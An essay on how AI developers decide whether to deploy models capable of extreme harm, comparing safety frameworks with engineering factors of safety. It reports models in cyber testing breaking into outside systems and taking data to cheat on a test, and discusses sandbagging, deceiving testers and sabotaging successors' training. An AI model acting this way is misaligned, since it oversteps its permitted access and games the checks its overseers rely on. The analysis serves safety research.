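# Safety margins for deploying AI systems capable of extreme harm

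## Extreme harm, dangerous capabilities and the decision to deploy

A safety margin is the distance people deliberately keep between a system's expected state and the point at which it becomes unacceptably dangerous. Engineers have long built such margins into bridges and aircraft. AI developers took up the question much later, because of general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from vast amounts of data to write, program, plan and operate other software. These models' abilities emerge from training, some of them unforeseen, and developers don't choose them one by one. A model that is good at biology or programming may also be good at parts of designing a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Its developer then has to decide whether to let anyone use it and, if so, who and under what protections.

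### What counts as extreme harm

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives rough figures for extreme harm of tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. It also counts severe disruption of the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. Twenty-one researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and various universities and institutes wrote the paper. The figures are orders of magnitude and would not settle a borderline case, and another of the paper's examples, a significant erosion of public discourse, is hard to measure at all. Developers do not all use the same threshold either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe potential harms, such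 as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, without specifying a number of deaths or dollars.

The 2023 definition also requires the harm to be extremely large "even relative to the scale of deployment". With most products, harm grows with the number of users. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, ten million users would mean about ten people at risk. Extreme harm is not proportional to the number of users, because one person who got working instructions for a contagious pathogen from a single conversation could start an epidemic among people who had never used the model. Malicious code can spread similarly, and a model able to copy itself onto other computers would increase the scale of its own deployment.

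Limiting a model to a small number of users does not guarantee safety. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose extreme risk even in a small, restricted release. A model's intended use is also a poor guide to its danger, since a model sold for a harmless purpose keeps its other capabilities.

Extreme harm is hard to cause, and even determined, well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. But if they fail because they lack skill, a model that supplies it removes the obstacle. Anthropic bases one of its danger levels on this worry, asking whether a model could replace expertise that perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have, and so let a well-funded team develop a new biological or chemical weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse.

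### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Research on dangerous models relies on a distinction between capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. A locksmith, for example, can open most of the front doors on a street, whether or not she tends to do so.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, evaluators at the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became the independent organisation METR, used the model to generate deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. The exercise provided evidence about GPT-4's capability to deceive a person, but very little about its propensity to do so, meaning how often it would deceive an ordinary user who had not asked for deception.

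Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: deception, attacking computer systems, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, planning over long periods, building other AI systems, situational awareness (for instance, recognising a test as a test) and self-proliferation (escaping the developer's computers and keeping copies of itself running elsewhere). They expected the worst scenarios to combine several of these. A model need not have every capability a scenario requires, because the user, a hired helper or another AI system can supply what is missing. A model's capability profile is the full range of what it can do.

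Capability and propensity call for different tests. To measure a capability, testers try to draw out the most the model can do, an effort known as elicitation. If a model writes a working attack program even once, that is nearly conclusive evidence that it has the capability. A failure is weaker evidence, because better elicitation might have succeeded. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. Propensity is even harder to establish, since testers cannot stage every situation that a model will encounter. For example, a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown.

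A model's capabilities lead to harm when a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm (misuse) or when the model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend (misalignment). A terrorist who asks a chatbot how to culture a pathogen is attempting misuse. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during the company's internal cyber testing. OpenAI responded by tightening the model's isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, and it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The model may have had no hidden aim and simply carried its task further than the testers meant it to, but this is still a recent, small-scale case of misalignment because the developer did not intend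 the behavior and no malicious user prompted it.

Misuse and misalignment can overlap. When a user talks a model out of its refusal to help with a weapon, the harmful intention is the user's, but the model has also failed to behave as its developer wanted. Shevlane and colleagues therefore list resistance to malicious users among the things that alignment tests should look for. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A developer can block a malicious customer's account, but that doesn't stop a model from causing trouble while it works for the developer's own staff.

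The 2023 paper excludes two other sources of harm. A model can do an important job badly, such as misreading a medical scan, and AI can also shift social, political and economic forces in damaging ways that no test of a single model would reveal.

### Kinds of deployment

Deploying a model means making it available for use. A developer can do this in a range of ways, which differ mainly in how much control the developer gives up.

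The most limited form of deployment is internal use, in which only the company's own staff and systems run the model, typically to write code and do research. This is a cautious choice with respect to misuse by outsiders, so long as nobody steals the model, but not with respect to misalignment. An AI system that writes much of a laboratory's code could insert subtle flaws. Anthropic now treats extensive use inside AI companies as the setting where sabotage is most plausible in the near term, because a model there may have the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained, or the evidence about their safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore makes internal deployment a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring, between research in sealed-off environments and external release.

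A developer can next admit vetted users. OpenAI did this with part of GPT-6 Astra, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company limited access to the strongest tools and prepared a separate version for everyone else. This approach is attractive because people who defend networks need many of the same abilities as people who attack them, but it depends heavily on the vetting. In plans it published in 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed to judge such users by their general trustworthiness and by how beneficial their purpose was.

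A public service lets anyone with an account use the model, while the model stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can filter users' requests and the model's answers, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

A developer loses nearly all control over a model when it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. If a tester finds a dangerous capability a month after launch, the developer can shut down a public service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The evidence for safety therefore has to be complete before the weights are released, and it has to cover what the model could do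 after other people modify it. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, so a developer that intends to offer a dangerous model only as a service must also protect the weights from theft.

Developers can make finer adjustments within each of these arrangements. Shevlane and colleagues list several, including the number of users, the applications a developer forbids, the tools a model can operate, how many actions it can take in a row unsupervised, and whether customers may train it further. They recommend gradual deployment, in which a developer starts small, gathers evidence, and then widens access. This works well for frequent faults but less well for rare and extreme ones, because a trial with a thousand users reveals little about something that one user in ten million would attempt.

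A developer can also hold a model back. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a delay in training instead. A developer that pauses only general release can still use a new model internally and give vetted users access to it, whereas a pause in training means there is no new model to use for the moment.

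### How safety frameworks connect tests to decisions

Since 2023, the leading developers have made these choices under their own published policies, called safety frameworks. A framework sets out which capabilities the company regards as dangerous and what must be in place before anyone uses a model that has them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Before February 2026, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with a framework.

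In a typical framework, evaluations measure what the model can do, and the developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said stronger protections become necessary. The threshold determines which safeguards the model needs. Someone with authority then judges whether the safeguards are good enough and decides whether to deploy it. METR also found commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the protections are ready.

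A model crosses one of Anthropic's capability thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to protecting such a model with automated filters, controls on who may be exempt from them, a continuing search for ways around them, and security measures. The threshold covers only what the model can do. Anthropic accounts for how likely anyone is to attempt an attack, and how many people it would kill, when it chooses the threshold and when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

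Astra went through this whole sequence in the late summer of 2026. Early evaluations suggested that it might reach Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and after more tests the company concluded that it did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. That finding called for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Two days later, on 3 September, the company released Astra broadly, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. A company may therefore still deploy a model that crosses a capability threshold, provided the people in charge find the safeguards sufficient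 under the stricter conditions that then apply. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

The frameworks change often. On its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current. In the original 2023 policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready in time (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Since the February 2026 rewrite, it has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. OpenAI's framework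 has been at version 2 since April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, reached version 3.1 on 17 April. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

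That reliance matters more because the standard is inexact and mostly expressed in adjectives. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic misuse will not become significantly more likely. Shevlane and colleagues, who would judge a model by what its capabilities would permit under misuse or misalignment, want "very strong" controls and "very strong" assurance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that the risks can never be precisely zero but thinks the right choices can make them "very small". A risk threshold, which states a limit on the probability and severity of harm, would replace these words with numbers.

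Suppose a developer is 95 per cent sure that its safeguards will hold. That is plenty for a photo-editing tool, because the company can fix a mistake and compensate the customer. But if a model has the capabilities described here, there is still a one-in-twenty chance that the safeguards will fail, and a failure could kill tens of thousands of people. How much safer than "probably safe" must a developer show such a model to be before deploying it?

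## Why a model is judged as if it will be misused or is misaligned

Shevlane and colleagues proposed that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile "would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". Before deploying such a model, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment tests, that the model will behave as intended. *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Google DeepMind's summary of their paper (Shevlane, 2023), calls this a "rule of thumb" and merges the two requirements into "an unusually high standard of safety".

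Developers who apply the rule assume that the model will be misused or is misaligned, then work out whether the result could be, for example, tens of thousands of deaths. They do not estimate how likely misuse or misalignment is. Because the rule covers misuse "and/or" misalignment, a model counts as highly dangerous even if it could cause such harm only when a malicious user misuses it, or only by pursuing its own aims.

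### The ingredients for extreme risk

The paper's diagram "Ingredients for extreme risk" shows why a model can be dangerous without being able to do everything itself. In the diagram, extreme harm requires two particular abilities plus either of two others. Each can come from the model, the user, or elsewhere, such as a hired worker or another AI system. The last ingredient is the harmful use of those abilities, which can result from misuse by the user, a failure of alignment in the model, or a mixture of both.

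Suppose a biological attack requires a design for the pathogen, materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the result. A microbiologist with a grievance and a well-stocked laboratory may lack only the design. A model that could supply only the design would give her the last thing she needs, but it would bring a teenager with no laboratory hardly any closer to causing an epidemic.

This makes the word "sufficient" harder to apply than it looks. If a model's abilities must be enough on their own, the rule does not cover the microbiologist's model. If they need only be enough when combined with whatever else a user might have, even a spreadsheet counts as highly dangerous, because a state weapons programme can supply everything else. A sensible reading is that a profile is sufficient if it lets people cause extreme harm who otherwise could not.

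*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses ladders and gates to explain much the same idea. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor's ladder is made of the money, skill, materials and staff it already has, and AI can add missing rungs. Google DeepMind similarly starts by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need.

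### The argument for assuming the worst

The paper states the rule in two sentences and offers no full argument for it. The rest of the paper and later work supply the materials for one:

1. A model's capabilities are easier to measure than its intentions.
2. Among a large number of users, some will be malicious.
3. Nobody can yet verify that a model is aligned.
4. The harm may be irreversible.
5. A developer should therefore classify a model's danger before giving any credit to its safeguards or its good behaviour.

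Tests can show that a model has a capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites cybersecurity tests in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of a block of memory. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

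A model that recognises a test might also fail it on purpose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that if it does, every statement about its capability contains an error that nobody can measure. So a developer can trust a finding that a model is highly dangerous much more than the absence of such a finding.

A model's intentions are even harder to assess. Testers can set up honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm unnoticed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that honeypots can reveal misalignment but can never provide robust evidence of alignment, since a sophisticated model may behave well only because it suspects a test.

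The claim about malicious users is based on arithmetic. If each user independently has a probability *p* of wanting to cause mass death, the chance that at least one of *n* users does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As an illustration, if *p* is one in ten million and there are 100 million users, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. If *p* is ten times smaller, the chance is still about 63 per cent.

A malicious user also needs the other ingredients for causing harm, and few people have them. An assessment of misuse risk therefore depends heavily on which attacker the developer has in mind. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy but no specialist knowledge or laboratory. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that a developer's testers could match a government's weapons scientists at drawing out what a model can do. Rescorla (2026),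 in a paper on AI and security, considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. If he is right, developers have good reason to assume misuse, but they will also struggle to provide the very strong controls that the rule requires.

Attempted misuse is almost certain once a model has enough users, whereas misalignment is a possibility that nobody can rule out. In a recent example of misalignment, CSIS reports that models undergoing OpenAI's internal cyber testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

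One such incident does not show that the next model will misbehave, and a developer who treats every unverified model as misaligned will probably be wrong about many of them. The assumption is still justified because wrongly trusting a model with these capabilities could kill tens of thousands of people, which is far worse than the time, money and useful work lost by wrongly suspecting one. If researchers learned to verify alignment, this argument would no longer apply, but the argument about malicious users still would.

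An epidemic cannot be undone, whereas a company can restore its computers after a cyberattack, though at great expense. AI Lab Watch's critique of OpenAI's policy, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that biological, chemical and cyber misuse were relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's computers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is plausible for hacking, where attacks come in every size, but much less reassuring for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful attack could be a large one.

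Average performance is a poor guide to the risk of extreme harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers should put limits on the worst outcomes, as nuclear regulators do, because a system can perform excellently on average and still fail rarely and severely. Unlike most engineers of highly reliable systems, alignment researchers also have to plan for attackers, who look for requests that a model's filters miss.

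Developers should classify a model by what it could do without its safeguards before they credit those safeguards. Suppose two models both fail to give instructions for making a nerve agent, one because it does not know how and the other because its developer has trained it to refuse, although it knows how. They may look equally safe in an ordinary test, but the second is safe only because of its refusal training, and a clever user may find a way around that. Unless the developer first asks what each model could do without the training, it may never see the need to test the training hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses capability tests to establish whether a model needs protections against misuse, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to establish whether those protections are good enough.

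### From classification to decision

Calling a model highly dangerous does not settle whether to deploy it. Conventional safety managers distinguish residual risk from inherent risk, the level before any protective measures, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain. A simplified calculation shows how the two relate:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an unhindered attempt succeeds × chance that the safeguards fail × deaths per successful attempt

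Suppose ten groups a year try to use a model for an attack, each with a 5 per cent chance of success without safeguards, and a successful attack would kill 50,000 people. The expected toll is 25,000 deaths a year without safeguards, and 250 with safeguards that fail one time in a hundred. The model's classification is the same in both cases because it depends only on whether an attempt could succeed without safeguards and how bad the result would be. The 2023 rule is cruder than a measure of inherent risk because it does not account for how often people try.

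The decision depends on the second number, and somebody has to judge whether 250 is acceptable. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a "risk owner" in safety-critical industries decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more to reduce it. The risk owner for an AI model is usually the developer, although most of the people a mistake would harm are outsiders.

Google DeepMind's framework follows the same sequence. If a model reaches none of the company's capability levels, the company deems the risk acceptable. If it reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company adds protections and then judges the residual risk, taking into account how well the protections work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do and how often similar harm has occurred. The company also considers evidence of alignment at this stage. For a lower tier of misalignment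 risk, it can accept a model that has reached the level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm.

The rule therefore permits deployment on conditions. People can easily confuse a model's capability level with the risk that remains after safeguards, as OpenAI's experience shows. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This was not simply a loosening, because in the version of the framework OpenAI adopted then, High is a capability threshold that doesn't depend on safeguards, so a High model can have low residual risk. The main difficulty, which AI Lab Watch raised at the time, is that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

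When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it described safeguards against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment", nearly the same pair as in the 2023 rule. OpenAI goes further than the rule by also requiring safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Shevlane and colleagues applied their two requirements to deployment, though they also wanted developers to evaluate models during training and before internal use.

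### Three hard cases

If only a hundred vetted experts can use a model, the same one-in-ten-million figure means the chance that any of them wants to cause mass death falls to about one in 100,000. The model's classification stays the same because its capabilities have not changed, but much weaker controls on misuse may be enough. There is still reason not to relax them too far, because an expert who turns malicious already has skill and equipment that most people lack, and vetting users does not address misalignment.

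Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment before a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body would find the residual risk acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. OpenAI's initial limits on Astra's strongest tools were stricter. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company blocked functions such as writing exploits at launch and planned to let trusted users do more complex work later.

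For a model with open weights, inherent and residual risk are almost the same, because the developer's safeguards do not constrain people who download the weights. The chance of failure in the calculation above rises to nearly one, and expected deaths rise from 250 back towards 25,000. Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers are also in essentially the same position as evaluators, because both can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

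A developer that wants to publish a model's weights would do better to change what the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues mention releasing a smaller version or trying to train particular capabilities out of the model, though the developer would have to check that other people could not easily restore them. The developer would still be uncertain about who would download the model and what they already have. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns open-weight models, recommends designing evaluations around the attacker. Google DeepMind can waive its recommended level of security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, but it must still find the residual risk of harm acceptable.

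A model that can explain how to grow a virus but loses track of any task longer than a few minutes poses little danger through misalignment. It may still count as highly dangerous under the rule, because a malicious user can keep track of the task and do the physical work.

How dangerous a misused model is depends on how much its knowledge helps the user. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. For novices, better instructions did not clearly lead to better laboratory work, at least with those models. A trained team with a working laboratory might get much more from the same instructions.

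If the knowledge is enough for such a team, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse. Read literally, the rule also requires very strong assurance of alignment, which seems excessive for a model that can barely act. It would make more sense to match the assurance to the ways the model could cause harm, and to test again whenever the developer gives it new tools or more autonomy.

### Objections to the rule

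Many everyday tools are dangerous if one assumes that somebody will misuse them. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare making a model that cannot be misused to making a computer that cannot be used for bad things. A phishing email, for instance, is an ordinary email except that it links to a harmful web page, which the model that wrote the email is never shown. Likewise, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary biology.

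The rule withstands this objection because it covers only extreme harm and only capabilities sufficient to cause it. A car or an email program is far from sufficient. A computer is necessary for a cyberattack, but its owner still has to provide the skill, and a model like Astra can add that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor even agree with the rule's central assumption, since they think any model can be misused. They disagree mainly about where defences belong. They would put most of them outside the model, in places such as email scanners, and use red teaming as an early warning of what attackers can now do. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, holds that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system around it. The 2023 rule is compatible with either arrangement, so long as the controls are very strong.

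A more damaging criticism is that capability alone predicts harm poorly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) states that capability-centred evaluations do not directly measure risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. *ANCHOR* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for testing isolated capabilities in researcher-designed scenarios without checking whether those capabilities lead to harm in realistic use.

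These critics are right that a developer cannot choose sensible safeguards from a test score alone. It also needs to know who might attack, by what route and with what help. The critics' case against the classification is weaker because it serves only as a screen, and a screen can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, as with smoke alarms. But false alarms from this screen can do harm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced for its strongest models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and restricting a model that is good at hacking also hampers people who use it to defend networks. So even the screen should require a credible path to extreme harm, not just a high score on a difficult test.

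The rule also leaves out the two sources of harm that the 2023 paper set aside, incompetence and AI's wider effects on society. Shevlane and colleagues thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness were best suited to incompetence. Both exclusions are reasonable for a paper about evaluation, but they make the rule incomplete as a test of whether a model is safe. Google DeepMind has since partly addressed the wider effects by setting capability levels for AI research, partly because a model that speeds up such research could worsen them. Incompetence remains outside the rule, and a model with no dangerous capability could still do enormous damage if a power grid operator relied on it for a job it does badly.

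## Safety margins in conventional engineering

The 2023 rule calls for "very strong" controls before a developer deploys a highly dangerous model, without specifying how strong. Engineers who build bridges, boilers and aircraft have faced a similar question since the nineteenth century, and they usually answer it with a number. People have probably always added spare strength to houses and tools, but Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, dates numerical factors of safety to about the second half of that century. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

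### The factor of safety

A factor of safety is the load a part can bear divided by the load its designers expect it to bear. If a hook breaks at ten tonnes and its maker rates it for two, the factor is five. Some safety margins are differences rather than ratios, such as the minimum distance air traffic controllers keep between two aircraft.

The usual safety factor for aircraft structures is 1.5. Designers work out the limit load, roughly the greatest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service, and multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Strength and deformation* (2010), a US rule for large aeroplanes, requires the structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

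The factor of 1.5 came from experience, not theory. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, designers in the early 1920s worked to a nominal factor of 2. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, when aircraft with roughly that factor were already flying safely. It applied the factor only to tail loads at first, then extended it as flight data came in. Designers avoid a higher factor mainly because it adds weight, although lowering it to 1.4 would cut an aircraft's structural weight by only about 4 per cent.

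Spacecraft designers often use a safety factor of 1.4, a value that came from a study of boosters for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, an Air Force spaceplane. They made up for the smaller margin with tighter control, such as launch-day updates to the software that limits loads during ascent and restrictions on how a spacecraft could fly on its return.

Lifting equipment has higher safety factors. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation sets general values of 4 for chains, 5 for ropes and 7 for textile slings, though the 7 is enough only if the maker can show that the material is very good and the manufacturing method suits the use. The regulation does not derive these numbers, but they are probably higher partly because extra weight matters less in a crane's rope than in an aircraft's wing, and because slings fray. The values generally double for machinery that lifts people, and a cage that hangs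 from ropes generally needs at least two of them, each with its own anchorage.

Toxicologists use a much larger factor because they know much less. They cannot ethically poison people to find a safe dose, so they take the highest dose that causes no observable harm in laboratory animals and divide it by 100. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable daily intake for a person is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams for someone who weighs 70 kilograms.

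*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces the default safety factor of 100 to Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration, who set it arbitrarily. Regulators later explained it as 10 for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for the differences among people. When another toxicologist calculated factors from the few substances with suitable data, they ranged from 1.2 to 7,500. The factor of 100 is therefore an adequate allowance at best, and nobody can say exactly how much protection it gives. It was once also meant to allow for chemicals that reinforce one another in the body. Regulators had dropped that purpose by the early 1980s but kept the factor at 100.

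### What the factor covers

Hansson lists five sources of failure that a factor of safety should compensate for: higher loads than the designers foresaw, weaker material than they expected, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe the first two with statistics. The other three are mistakes or gaps in the engineers' understanding, and it is hard to see how anyone could adjust a calculation to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

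Zipay and his co-authors, all NASA structural engineers, would reject much of that list. In their account, the aircraft factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It doesn't cover a faulty analysis, a poor design, variation in the material or a misdrilled hole. If spare strength saves a badly built aircraft, they regard that as luck. Engineers allow for variation in the material separately, by starting from strength values that tests have established to an agreed statistical standard, and then apply the factor.

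The NASA engineers take a stricter view than Hansson, because they describe what a designer may rely on spare strength to absorb, and he describes what it can absorb. Their view makes sense for aircraft, because storms sometimes exceed the design limit, and a designer who has let careless analysis use up the safety factor has no spare strength left for them. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in turbulence far beyond its design limit. In 1979 a Boeing 727 fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds over Michigan and suffered substantial structural damage, but it landed with nobody killed.

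Engineers use a larger safety factor when they are less certain about a part. eCFR's *Special factors of safety*, part of the US rules for smaller aeroplanes, requires an extra factor for any part whose critical design value is uncertain, and for parts that are likely to deteriorate before their replacement or that vary because of how workers make or inspect them. But no set increase in the factor makes up for a given amount of uncertainty. Zipay and colleagues object to some spacecraft engineers' habit of using a factor of 2 as a reason not to test a structure at all. US aviation rules accept analysis in place of tests only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the analysis to be reliable.

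### Probabilistic design

Two structures with the same factor can have very different chances of failing. Suppose that a part's strength and load are independent, that each follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), and that mean strength is 15 and mean load is 10. The part fails when the load exceeds the strength, so the chance of failure is

P = Φ(−(15 − 10) / √(*s*² + *l*²))

where *s* and *l* are the standard deviations of strength and load, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With standard deviations of 1.5 and 2, the square root is 2.5. Failure is then two standard deviations below the mean, and its probability is about 2.3 per cent. If better manufacturing and tighter control of loads halve the standard deviations to 0.75 and 1, failure is four standard deviations away and its probability is about 3 in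 100,000. The factor of safety is 1.5 both times, yet one part is about 700 times more likely to fail than the other. To make the riskier part equally safe through strength alone, an engineer would have to raise its mean strength to 20, a factor of 2.

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor, because strength and load both vary. Their ratio is therefore a statistical distribution, and on this view no single value of it has any engineering significance. Engineers who practise probabilistic design choose an acceptable probability of failure and design the part to meet it.

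However, the probability of failure depends heavily on the extreme ends of the distributions, where engineers have the least data. Hansson notes that experiments on materials often cannot distinguish between two plausible distributions that nearly agree in the middle but differ greatly in the tails. The last column below shows how much this can matter in the example. It replaces the bell curve for the gap between strength and load with a fatter-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) that has the same mean and standard deviation.

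| Standard deviations of strength and load | Factor of safety | Chance of failure, bell curve | Chance of failure, fatter tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2 | 1.5 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.75 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The choice of curve changes the answer about a hundredfold for the safer part but hardly at all for the riskier one. An engineer with a few dozen test results could not tell which curve was right.

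Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but in most applications the uncertainties prevent it from producing an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

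Hansson imagines a ship whose builder has calculated that it is practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake and the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance of sinking is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

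Engineering practice has moved towards combining safety factors with probabilistic methods. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, favour keeping safety factors but setting them from statistical studies of load and strength. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, observes that a probabilistic approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, yet engineers still add robustness and quality assurance. Muller and Schmid, in a history of the aircraft safety factor for the US Air Force, expected engineers to use reliability methods more but still to need some safety factor.

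As the critics argue, one can infer little about safety from a factor of 1.5 without knowing how much strength and load vary. Safety factors are still useful when the probabilities are largely guesswork, as Doorn and Hansson argue. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) rightly calls such rules decision methods, not criteria of rightness. A factor of 5 does not guarantee that a rope is safe, but requiring it is a sensible way to choose a rope without complete data.

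### Barriers, fail-safes and single failures

A factor of safety makes one part stronger, whereas defence in depth adds layers of protection in case that part fails. In a typical nuclear power station, metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency cooling protects these barriers, and evacuation plans protect people nearby if the barriers fail. Hansson describes a similar arrangement for burying Sweden's nuclear waste, with copper canisters inside a layer of clay, deep in rock chosen to slow any leak. The full series of barriers makes sense because the copper might fail for a reason nobody has thought of, even though the series is unnecessary by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis.

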